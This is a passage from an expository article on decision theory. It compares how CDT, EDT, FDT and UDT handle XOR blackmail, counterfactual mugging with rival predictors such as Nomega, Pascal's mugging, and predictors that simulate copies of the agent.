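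Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor fills box B if the agent would take only box B after seeing it full. The driver's lift corresponds to the million, and the $1,000 fare to the money the agent leaves in box A. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vivid image of dying in the desert, or the moral overtones of cheating someone who has saved your life, may explain the difference.

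If keeping a promise is worth more than $1,000 to the agent, CDT and EDT also recommend paying. The theories therefore disagree, and the problem can be used to test them, only if the agent cares about nothing except its life and its money.

Once the passenger is in the city, refusing to pay the driver saves $1,000 and doesn't undo the rescue. Someone who would pay the driver but refuse Omega might still say that the passenger has received something in return. But to recommend paying without appealing to gratitude or honesty, a theory has to evaluate the choice from before the rescue, and people who refuse Omega in Nesov's problem reject evaluating the choice from an earlier point.

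### XOR blackmail

The next request comes with news about the agent's house. "XOR" is a term from logic that means "exactly one of the two". In the version told by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested its house, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these statements is true:

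- the house has termites;
- the agent will pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule, and the agent receives it.

An EDT agent that receives the letter pays. It reasons that if it pays, the house has no termites and it loses $1,000, but if it refuses, the house has termites and it loses $1,000,000.

A CDT agent knows that paying won't remove any termites. If *q* is its probability that the house has them, refusing costs an expected $1,000,000*q* and paying costs $1,000 more, so it refuses. An FDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. In its diagram, what its procedure would do affects the letter but not the termites.

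Suppose that 10 houses in every 100 have termites. The table shows what happens to 100 agents with each policy.

| Policy | 10 houses with termites | 90 houses without termites | Average loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | No letter, each loses $1,000,000 | Letter, each loses $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | Letter, each loses $1,000,000 | No letter, no loss | $100,000 |

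UDT recommends refusing, because the number of infested houses is the same either way and payers lose $90,000 in total. EDT correctly calculates that every payer who receives a letter has a sound house and every refuser who receives one has termites. Paying therefore seems to protect the house if we look only at recipients, but it only changes who receives a letter, because the predictor writes to different houses in the two cases.

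The defence of EDT that appeals to the smoker's craving fails in XOR blackmail because the letter itself creates the connection between paying and having no termites. The agent's knowledge of its own inclinations therefore doesn't help. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent pays even if it already expects to pay. It refuses only if it assigns paying a probability of zero.

An earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein uses larger sums. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent uses the same rule to decide whether to ask for $100 million. EDT again recommends paying, as it does whenever the demand is smaller than the threatened loss. The policy of paying costs an average of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for refusing. The agent pays more often when the disaster is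 less likely.

### Threats made only to those who will pay

UDT and FDT also recommend refusing a more familiar sort of blackmail, but this time CDT, like EDT, recommends paying. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent pays $1,000. Because publication would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

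Once the program is running, CDT and EDT both compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and recommend paying. FDT and UDT compare the policies of paying and refusing. If the blackmailer always recognises a payer, the policy of paying costs $1,000. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*, the policy of refusing costs an expected $1,000,000*e*. FDT and UDT therefore recommend refusing when *e* is below 0.1%, even if the agent has received the blackmailer's message and knows that she has made a mistake. When *e* is above 0.1%, they recommend paying.

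### The verdicts, and a common slip

The table assumes a very accurate predictor in every case and an agent that cares only about the stated costs and prizes.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both | Take one | Take one | Take one |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Symmetric version | Refuse | Pay if its two answers are linked | Pay | Pay |
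| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Threats made only to payers | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

CDT and EDT give different answers in Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail. FDT and UDT agree with EDT in Newcomb's problem and with CDT in XOR blackmail. In counterfactual mugging, Parfit's hitchhiker and ordinary blackmail, CDT and EDT give one answer, and FDT and UDT give another. In the symmetric version, CDT and UDT always give different answers, but CDT and EDT differ only if the agent thinks its answers on heads and tails are correlated. FDT and UDT give the same answer in all of these problems.

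Updating for one theory but not for another can easily produce a wrong entry. EDT as usually defined takes into account that the agent is already in the city, so it is a mistake to say that it recommends paying Parfit's driver because people who pay usually get the lift. UDT doesn't update on the coin landing tails, so seeing tails gives it no reason to recommend refusing Omega. In XOR blackmail, it is a mistake to evaluate CDT before the letter arrives and EDT afterwards. Before the letter arrives, EDT also recommends refusing, because adopting a policy of refusal isn't evidence of termites.

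MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, help to prevent this mistake by separating two choices in a decision theory: whether to condition on what the agent has observed, and whether to condition on the act or to intervene, and on what to intervene. They point out that an updateless version of CDT is possible, and that it would take one box when both boxes are transparent. If Omega and the driver base their forecasts on the agent's decision rule, and the agent imagines setting that rule before they examine it, updateless CDT also recommends paying both. Updateless EDT does too, and both theories recommend against paying when the termite letter arrives.

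The disagreements over counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker come mainly from updating, not from the difference between causation and evidence. But an updateless version of CDT doesn't always agree with UDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who predicts an artificial agent's behavior from a copy of its original source code. The agent can still rewrite itself before she decides whether to make the threat. Updateless CDT recommends paying her, because it treats what she learns from the old code as beyond the agent's influence. UDT recommends refusing, because the old code and the agent's present reasoning would reach the same conclusion.

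## How rival predictors in the prior change the answer

UDT recommends paying Omega in counterfactual mugging if the coin's outcome is the only uncertainty in the prior. A wider prior might also include Nomega, an imagined rival predictor that rewards people who would refuse Omega. If Nomega is likely enough under that prior, UDT recommends refusing to pay, even if the agent never meets Nomega.

### Nomega

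A commenter called Caspian introduced the rival predictor, "No-mega", in the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*. In *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, a completely trustworthy No-mega appears and describes Omega's deal, but asks the agent no questions and offers it no choices. No-mega predicts whether the agent would have paid if it had met Omega instead and Omega had asked for $100. It gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have refused, and nothing otherwise.

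A forum post from November 2020 put both predictors into a single prior and made them equally likely.

| Situation | Prior | Policy of paying Omega | Policy of refusing Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.50 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

With this prior, UDT recommends refusing. More generally, if Nomega has probability *n* and Omega has probability 1 − *n*, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *n*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *n*. UDT therefore recommends paying when *n* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331.

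Caspian asked a similar question about a magic box that releases No-mega with a known probability, and a reply in the thread put the threshold at 9/29, or about 0.310. That figure is wrong because the reply counted $10,000 as 10 units but $100 as 1 unit instead of 0.1.

A realistic prior would give most of its weight to worlds with neither predictor. Both policies earn the same in those worlds, so only the ratio of the two predictors' probabilities matters. UDT recommends paying if Nomega is less than 0.495 times as likely as Omega, whether their probabilities are near one half or near one in a billion. The threshold is this low because Omega pays only on heads, while Nomega always pays. If Nomega also tossed a coin and paid only on heads, it would have to be 99% as likely as Omega to change the recommendation.

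No-mega's protocol must also specify what the predicted agent knows. In reply to Caspian, Yudkowsky said he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega. He would therefore get the $10,000 only if No-mega asked what he would do if he knew about it.

### Why updating protects an agent from Nomega

CDT and EDT condition on having met Omega, so they ignore Nomega. This makes no difference after tails, when both theories recommend refusing to pay anyway, but it matters if the agent can commit earlier. Suppose Omega has appeared but has not yet tossed the coin or made its forecast, and the agent can sign a contract that binds it to pay on tails. A CDT or EDT agent signs, as before. A UDT agent whose prior made Nomega and Omega equally likely refuses to sign, because the same policy would forfeit $10,000 in Nomega's world.

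UDT agents still respond to what they see. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 75% chance that a sign offers $5 for pressing a red button and a 25% chance that it offers $5 for pressing a green button. If the agent sees the green sign, it presses green. It still weights the red-sign world at 75%, but its response to the green sign makes no difference there. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, its response to Omega's request affects what it gets on tails, on heads and in Nomega's world.

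Some commenters overlooked that Nomega doesn't have to exist in the same world as Omega. One argued that once Omega has appeared, its probability is about 1 and Nomega's is almost zero. Another compared the probability of seeing Omega with the much smaller probability of seeing Omega while Nomega also watches. Both were right about what the agent should believe after seeing Omega, but UDT still gives weight to Nomega's payment in a world that the agent now knows isn't actual.

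CDT and EDT also depend on a prior, as the case of rival motives in Newcomb's problem showed. But UDT, unlike them, keeps a rival predictor in its calculations even after evidence has ruled it out.

### Rivals that might cancel

For every predictor that rewards refusers, one can imagine another that rewards payers. Nomega's counterpart in the thread is Metanomega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid Omega. If the two are equally likely, their effects cancel and UDT recommends paying.

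The match doesn't have to be exact. Let *o*, *n* and *m* be the prior probabilities of Omega, Nomega and Metanomega. UDT recommends paying when

4,950*o* + 10,000*m* > 10,000*n*,

which means that *n* − *m* must be less than 0.495*o*. Even if Metanomega were ten times as likely as Omega, Nomega could be 4% more likely than Metanomega without changing the recommendation.

The allowed difference between *n* and *m* shrinks as the rivals' rewards grow. If Nomega and Metanomega each pay $10 billion, *n* − *m* must be less than about half a millionth of *o*. An agent may know of no reason to favour either rival, but this hardly shows that its prior balances them so precisely. One defender of cancellation admitted that they couldn't prove that tiny differences wouldn't dominate when the stakes are high.

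A predictor that reversed Omega's rule would reward refusers on heads. If it made Omega's speech, it would be lying, and UDT would still recommend paying if such liars were less than 98% as likely as honest Omegas. If it honestly announced its own rule, the agent would hear a different speech and could have a policy of answering that speech differently.

### Excluding Nomega from the problem

Nesov's defenders also reply that the Nomega argument proves too much. Someone could just as easily add a predictor that pays $50,000 to people who would pay Omega, or one that rewards defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By adding predictors freely, an author could make UDT recommend anything in any problem. The author must therefore exclude these extra predictors, just as someone describing a laboratory experiment assumes that nothing will fall on the apparatus.

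A contributor to *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* defends this exclusion by comparing thought experiments to tests, arguing that if anti-muggers interfere with a test, its author should change it. This is a good reason to use Nesov's problem to compare theories. It justifies saying that UDT recommends paying when the prior contains Omega and no relevant rivals, but it doesn't establish what UDT would recommend with a realistic prior.

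An agent inside the story couldn't establish Nomega's exclusion by observation. Omega might prove that Nomega doesn't exist, but to affect UDT's recommendation, it would have to prove that the agent's prior had never given Nomega much weight, which is much harder.

A compromise is for the agent to ignore the result of the coin toss but keep its knowledge that Omega exists. It then ranks policies as if it had heard the rules but not the result, and paying is again worth $4,950. The person who started the thread objected that if the agent may update on meeting Omega, it should also be allowed to update on tails. They added that if it may not update at all, it should follow the policy that was best before it had heard of Omega or the coin toss.

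The button example suggests that the agent can treat a fact as known if it holds in every world that the agent's answer affects. The coin's result fails this condition because the answer on tails affects the payment on heads. Omega's existence meets it only if no Nomega would reward the opposite answer, and the dispute is about whether the prior contains such a Nomega. The compromise is therefore a reasonable simplification, but it doesn't refute the Nomega argument.

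### Nomega takes longer to describe

The most promising reply gives a reason to assign Nomega a lower prior probability. Another contributor to the thread suggests that a real agent would use something like the universal prior (or Solomonoff prior). Under this prior, a hypothesis that takes *L* bits to write as a computer program has a weight of about 2 to the power −*L*, so each extra bit halves the weight.

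Nomega's rule refers to what the agent would do if Omega asked for money. A full description of Nomega must therefore include Omega's offer as well as Nomega's own rule. If this takes *k* extra bits, Nomega has 2 to the power −*k* times Omega's weight. For a Nomega that pays *R* dollars, UDT recommends paying Omega when

*R* / 2^*k* < 4,950.

| Nomega's reward | Extra bits needed before UDT recommends paying Omega |
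|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2 |
| $1 million | 8 |
| $10 billion | 21 |
| $10^100 | 320 |

One extra bit isn't quite enough at equal stakes, because refusing is then worth $5,000 and paying $4,950, but two bits are enough. Even 21 bits is less than a computer normally uses to store three letters.

In the discussion of the 2020 post, one commenter objected that Nomega could predict the agent without simulating a meeting with Omega. That is true, but Nomega's program must still specify which choice it predicts. The defender of the reply gave the example of 100 extra bits, which would outweigh any reward up to about $6 × 10^33.

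The argument is less secure for very large rewards, because large numbers can have short descriptions. The expression "10^100" takes six characters, or 48 bits in ordinary text, but a reward of that size needs a penalty of 320 bits. Description length also depends on the programming language, so a difference of two bits in one language might disappear in another.

A rival predictor may change the answer even if its rule doesn't refer to Omega. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an agent that begins with a 50% probability of living in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy agrees with a theory that updates. If their reward is larger than what the agent stands to gain from Omega, UDT recommends refusing Omega on Earth. The lizards' rule might be no longer than Omega's when written down.

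A reader objected that anti-lizard worlds, which punish whatever the lizards reward, would offset Lizard World. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out. He still expects that possibilities that seem delusional to us will often influence a UDT agent more than its knowledge of its own world does, unless someone designs its broad prior to prevent this.

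### Pascal's mugging

Large rewards at tiny probabilities cause a similar problem for agents that do update. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in describing a mugger who asks an agent how likely he is to keep any promise he makes. The agent says one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for $20 and promises $100 quadrillion tomorrow. The promise has an expected value of $100, so handing over the $20 appears to gain the agent $80.

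One response is to apply a reversal test, checking whether the same reasoning supports the opposite act equally well. The agent can imagine an anti-mugger who will pay an even larger sum to anyone who refuses. If the agent has no reason to think either one more likely than the other, it should ignore both.

A critic of the test gave the example of a robber with a gun, who might plan to shoot only people who hand over their wallets. What we know about robbers makes this less likely than a plan to shoot only people who refuse. Under the test, we therefore dismiss a threat or promise only when the evidence doesn't favour it over its reverse.

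Applying the reversal test to Omega gives Nomega. For an agent that updates, an honest announcement from Omega is strong evidence that it faces Omega and not Nomega. UDT can't use the announcement in this way, so any reason to favour Omega must already be in the prior. Nomega can change a UDT agent's decision without ever appearing, unlike Pascal's mugger, who has to appear and make a promise.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* compares three rates at which a promise's probability might fall as the promised reward grows. If the probability falls more slowly than the reward rises, the mugger can always succeed by promising more. If it falls in proportion or faster, promising more doesn't help him. The page favours a proportional fall because, with a faster one, an agent might accept 2,000 requests for a penny, each with a small promised reward, but reject a single request for $20 with the same total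 reward.

The universal prior doesn't meet this standard for sums like $10^100, because their probability falls much less than the reward rises. A UDT agent that uses this prior and values every dollar equally would refuse Omega because of some Nomega offering a large enough reward, unless a Metanomega balanced it.

Limiting how much the agent can value any reward would help. If no reward were worth more to it than $1 billion, a penalty of 18 bits would be enough against any single Nomega. But *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that once an agent reached its limit, it would have no reason to do anything further.

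The economist Robin Hanson suggested instead assigning a low probability to claims that one person can affect a vast number of others. That might justify refusing a mugger who threatens quadrillions of people, but it wouldn't help with a Nomega that pays only the agent.

### An urn instead of a coin

Even without Nomega, the agent's prior may be hard to identify. *Counterfactual Mugging v Subjective Probability* (2009) replaces the fair coin with an urn containing one marble, either red or blue. Omega looks at the marble. If it is blue, Omega asks the agent for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives the agent 1,000 units, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid had the marble been blue.

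Let *r* be the probability of red. The policy of paying is worth 1,000*r* − 1,000(1 − *r*), or 2,000*r* − 1,000, so UDT recommends it only when *r* is above one half. Because the stakes are equal, a small change in *r* near one half can reverse the recommendation. With Nesov's amounts, a rough estimate of the probability is enough, because paying is the better policy unless tails was at least about 99% likely.

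The agent has spent years investigating the marble, and its estimate has gone up and down. Unknown to the agent, a community has been running a prediction market on the colour that takes the agent's estimates into account. Omega now announces that the marble is blue, asks for payment and shows the agent a chart of the market's prices. The table uses invented figures to show how much depends on which probability the agent uses.

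| Source of the probability | Probability of red | Value of the policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before any investigation | 0.5 | 0 |
| After early research | 0.7 | 400 |
| The agent's own estimate just before Omega arrived | 0.4 | −200 |
| The market's latest price | 0.6 | 200 |
| After Omega announced the colour | 0 | −1,000 |

One commenter said the agent should use its current belief, since that already includes all its earlier evidence. But its current belief also includes Omega's announcement, so the agent would always refuse. Another commenter excluded the announcement and compared the task with hindsight bias in legal cases, where a court has to judge how likely an accident seemed before it happened.

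UDT can give a definite answer if the problem specifies what Omega predicts. Suppose that when the marble is red, Omega predicts what this agent would do if it had the same research and chart but was told the marble was blue. The research and chart are then the same in both worlds that the answer affects, so the agent can use them. It must ignore the announced colour, which is the only difference between those worlds.

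The agent should use the best estimate that the research and the chart together support, whatever it estimated earlier. Since the market price of 0.6 already reflects the agent's estimates, the agent has good reason to adopt that price as its probability and pay, just as Hoang's agent would adopt a better-informed predictor's probability.

If Omega instead predicts what the agent would have done with no research, the agent's current answer doesn't affect the prediction. Paying costs 1,000 units if the marble is blue and gains nothing if it is red, so UDT recommends refusing.

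### Which prior to use

Writers on UDT have tried to keep its answer to counterfactual mugging without letting every odd possibility in the prior influence the agent forever. The LessWrong reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Proposals differ over which changes to allow.

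Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, but that a broad prior also gives rise to Lizard World. He considers a principle called Eventual Learning, under which an agent ranks policies using the beliefs it held at an earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward. The agent therefore eventually uses every piece of evidence, but only after a delay.

He illustrates the principle with an Omega that returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that follows standard UDT pays every week, since each payment is as good a deal under the prior as the first. After 100 weeks, it has paid $10,000 for a benefit it will never receive. An agent that follows Eventual Learning eventually accepts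 that the coin landed tails and stops paying.

The delay could also solve the Nomega problem for some agents. If an agent learned years ago that its world has Omega and no Nomega, its older beliefs may include that fact but not today's coin toss, in which case it would pay. But in Nesov's version, the agent learns about Omega and the coin in the same conversation, so its older beliefs can't include one without the other.

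A critic can object that an agent expecting to update has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't update. Demski replies that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged either. An agent with a poor enough prior might rewrite itself out of ignorance. He uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that UDT can conflict with learning, and doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

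Demski also discusses treating the prior as the result of a bargain between hypotheses. A fair bargain might limit how much a hypothesis like Lizard World influences the agent's behavior everywhere else. But in counterfactual mugging, the agent on tails only loses by paying, and the agent on heads has nothing to offer in return. The bargain would therefore have to cover other exchanges too, and Demski has not worked out the details.

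Another suggestion is that the agent should learn which prior is right. A reader objected that ordinary UDT can already do this, and gave the example of two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other causing a loss of $10,000. If a long calculation reveals which is which, a UDT agent with enough time will do the calculation and open the one with the $100.

Demski agreed that UDT can learn when each hypothesis concerns only its own world. It may fail with what he calls nosy neighbours, hypotheses under which what happens in other worlds also matters. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and will later find out which. Making rainbows is worth 100 if it values rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 if it values puppies. The policy of finding out and then making whichever it values has an expected value of 95.

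Now suppose that each hypothesis gives equal value to what the agent makes in the other world. The policy of always making rainbows is then worth 200 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of 100. UDT therefore recommends making rainbows even after the agent learns that it values puppies.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) focuses on possibilities the agent has never considered. When the agent becomes aware of one, it replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have started with. It then follows the best policy under the new prior, among those consistent with its past actions. As with the striped beads, this is a change of prior and not an ordinary update.

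Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. If both dare, they crash and Alice gets −10. She gets −1 if she swerves when the predictor dares, and 0 if she dares when it swerves. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will always dare, but a "crazy" predictor dares whatever she will do. Always daring therefore has an expected payoff of −10 times the probability that the predictor is crazy, while swerving when the predictor dares gets her −1. Alice should plan to swerve if the predictor is more than 10% likely to be crazy.

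Suppose Alice has never considered a crazy predictor until she sees the predictor dare. If she then decides that this possibility deserved a prior of one half, she swerves. But a normal predictor can foresee this and dare in order to put the idea in her head. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by sticking to her original plan. Macé and colleagues prove that an agent can't always follow the best policy under its revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy.

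An open-minded agent that had never heard of Nomega would have to assign it a prior after reading Caspian's comment. Under the earlier calculation, the agent should then refuse Omega if it decides that Nomega's prior should have been at least half of Omega's. Someone who wanted the agent to refuse would have a reason to tell it about Nomega, and someone who wanted it to pay could describe Metanomega. A rule called reverse Bayesianism requires an agent to keep the ratios between its old probabilities unchanged when it learns of a new possibility. The rule would keep heads and tails equally likely, but it wouldn't determine how likely Nomega should be.

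*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) points out that, in the version of the mugging that uses a digit of pi, consistency seems to require an AI to keep an unchanging "logical prior" over mathematical facts. The AI would then keep paying even when the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs it briefly and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy for using what the inductor learns later. In a mugging based on a digit of pi, the agent's answer depends on how long the inductor runs before the agent chooses its policy. If the inductor stops before working out the digit, the agent can still treat both results as possible and pay. If it runs long enough to determine that the digit is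 the losing one, the agent refuses. The post concedes that the method probably won't provide the insight that a real solution should.

Dai has since written, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that he is no longer sure UDT is on the right track. He lists extending updatelessness to mathematical facts among several unsolved problems.

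## When the predictor consults a copy of the agent

UDT recommends one-boxing and paying Omega because it ranks policies. The same answers can also be defended within CDT by changing what the agent believes about its own situation. Suppose the predictor forecasts by running the agent's decision procedure as a program, which receives the same description of the problem as the agent. The agent then can't tell whether it is the original, choosing between real boxes, or the copy whose answer determines what goes into box B.

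### Newcomb's problem with a copy

Let *s* be the agent's probability that it is the copy, and suppose it cares only about how much money the original wins. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If it is the original, the contents are already settled and taking one box costs $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when

*s* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000,

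which means that *s* must exceed 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the figure for an agent that thinks the two possibilities equally likely. One-boxing is then worth $499,500 more than two-boxing. The idea is older, and they credit it to several writers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2005.

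This CDT agent thinks its choice determines either the prediction or the original's action, but it doesn't know which. An FDT agent thinks its choice determines both.

### Counterfactual mugging with a copy

In counterfactual mugging, suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega runs one copy of the agent, tells it that the coin landed tails, and awards the original the $10,000 if the copy agrees to pay $100. An agent that hears the request is equally likely to be the original after tails or the copy after heads. The expected value of paying is therefore $4,950, the same as that of the paying policy before the toss. CDT recommends paying whenever *s* is above 1/101. EDT now recommends paying too, because an agent that hears "tails" can no longer be sure that the coin landed tails.

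This version weakens the usual assumption that Omega is honest, because Omega tells the copy something false. An agent that believed everything Omega said would conclude that the coin had landed tails and that it was therefore the original, so it would refuse.

For CDT to recommend paying, Omega must also base its prediction on the copy's answer. Suppose Omega predicts in some other way, but a friend of the agent runs a copy whenever the coin lands heads and imitates Omega's request to it. The agent still has an even chance of being a copy, but a copy's answer no longer affects the prize. Paying costs $100 if the agent is the original and gains nothing if it is a copy, so CDT recommends refusing.

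### Two copies and one prize

Counting copies can lead an agent to accept a bad deal. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails and gives only $100 on heads, and it runs two copies on heads instead of one. A policy of paying loses $0.50 on average (0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101). But an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the original or either copy assigns a 2/3 chance to being a copy. If it credits each copy with winning the whole $100, paying seems to be worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

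The agent has counted one prize twice. The problem has to specify what Omega does with the two answers, because that determines how much each copy contributes.

| How Omega decides whether to give $100 | Effect of one copy paying, if the other pays | Effect of one copy paying, if the other refuses | Best policy before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one copy, picked at random | $50 | $50 | Refuse |
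| Requires both copies to pay | $100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Requires at least one copy to pay | $0 | $100 | Pay 49.5% of the time |

If Omega follows one copy at random, each copy is responsible for $50 on average. Paying is then worth 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, a loss of about 33 cents, so CDT correctly recommends refusing.

If the $100 comes only when both copies pay, CDT's answer depends on what the agent expects the other copy to do. An agent sure that the other copy will pay correctly concludes that its own payment would bring in the whole $100, so it pays. An agent sure that the other copy will refuse also refuses. Philosophers call a policy ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. Always paying and always refusing are both ratifiable here, although always paying loses money.

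If one payment is enough, an agent can do better by randomising. When each copy pays independently with probability 0.495, Omega gives the prize about 74% of the times the coin lands heads, and the agent gains $12.25 on average.

### Halfing and thirding

The 2/3 in that example came from counting copies, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent should count them. They usually discuss this through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Halfers say that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once. Thirders say 1/3, because only a third of the expected wakings follow heads.

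The halfer and thirder rules both apply to copies. A halfer keeps the prior probability of each possible world and divides it evenly among the copies in that world. A thirder gives each situation a probability proportional to the number of times the agent can expect to face it, a rule also known as the self-indication assumption.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difference with a predictor that is 75% accurate. It tosses a coin. On heads, it fills box B with probability 1/2. On tails, it runs a copy of the agent and fills box B only if the copy one-boxes. A halfer gives itself a 1/4 chance of being the copy, and a thirder gives itself 1/3. With the usual prizes, a CDT agent one-boxes in either case.

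With a smaller prize, the agent's choice can depend on whether it halves or thirds. If box B may hold only $2,500, a policy of one-boxing is worth $1,875 and a policy of two-boxing $1,625. A CDT agent that halves calculates the advantage of one-boxing as 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125, so it two-boxes, which is the worse policy. An agent that thirds values one-boxing at about $167 more than two-boxing, which is the true advantage of $250 divided by 1.5, the average number of times the agent makes the choice.

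An EDT agent needs the halfer rule instead. It treats its act as evidence of what every copy does, so its calculation already includes all the copies. If it also gives more weight to worlds with more copies, it counts them twice. For the $101 request, an EDT thirder makes the same mistake that gave $33, while an EDT halfer correctly calculates a loss of $0.50.

### When CDT can follow UDT's policy

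*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) proves a general link between CDT with thirding and UDT. It considers an agent that passes through a series of situations. In each one, the agent receives an observation and acts, with no memory of earlier observations. The series has a finite number of steps on average. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging both fit this description if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent.

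She shows that a CDT agent that uses thirding and expects to follow the best policy never has a reason to depart from it. Suppose a policy sometimes takes one act after a certain observation, although CDT with thirding rates another act higher. Moving a tiny amount of probability from the first act to the second changes the policy's value. The total change is the sum of the gains from this shift in each situation where the agent might make that observation, with each gain multiplied by how often the agent expects to be in that situation. Thirding's probabilities are proportional to those frequencies, so the shift raises the policy's value, which means the original policy wasn't the best one.

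The case in which both copies must pay shows that the converse is false. Another example is a driver who passes two identical junctions and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first junction is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so he should keep driving. But if he expects to leave at every junction, he must be at the first one now. Driving on would only take him to the second, where he would leave and get 0, so CDT tells him to leave now. UDT compares whole policies, so it tells him to keep driving.

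Commenters pointed out that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had published a version of Taylor's result in 1997. Taylor left open what happens when the agent and the predictor can simulate each other.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and twins that resemble the agent without running it. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice and forgets the first decision. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. She would cooperate with the same probability if she ran three copies of Dorothea before each decision, then copied the majority 5/6 of the time and did the opposite otherwise.

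Dorothea can therefore reason as if six copies of her existed, which gives her a 6/7 chance of being one of them. CDT with thirding then approves of three policies: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. The third has the highest expected value of all policies, and the second has the lowest. When CDT approves of several policies, its approval is evidently a weak reason to choose any one of them.

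The method works when small changes in the agent's odds produce smooth changes in the other party's odds. It can fail when the other party's odds jump suddenly, as with a predictor that fills box B unless the agent is certain to take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in at least one problem with such a jump, no reasonable way of assigning credence among copies lets CDT approve of the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, believes that its own act makes that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to situations that can't arise.

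### Objections to the argument from copies

A predictor may not need a copy of the agent. It could read the agent's published essays or DNA, neither of which contains anything that is making a choice. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps still think it might be the prediction, because whether it identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves. This seems hard to accept if the predictor only writes "one box" on a card. Those words match the agent's choice, but an agent wondering what it is can rule out being words on a card.

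The objection has less force when the agent doesn't know the predictor's method. Suppose the agent gives probability *q* to the predictor running one copy and thinks that its choice has no effect on box B if there is no copy. A thirder then gives probability *q*/(1 + *q*) to being the copy, which exceeds 1/1,001 when *q* is above 0.1%. CDT can therefore recommend one-boxing even if the agent thinks that a copy is very unlikely. But an agent that is certain there is no copy still takes both boxes, however accurate the predictor is, so this argument doesn't show that accuracy alone is enough reason to one-box.

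Another objection is that a copy might lack conscious experience. An agent that knew it was conscious, and knew that copies weren't, would know that it was the original. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, reply that this can't help an agent that is a computer program. Such an agent receives its whole environment as a stream of bits, and a simulator can in principle supply the same stream. Programmers already test many simple programs this way, and those programs can't distinguish a test from real use.

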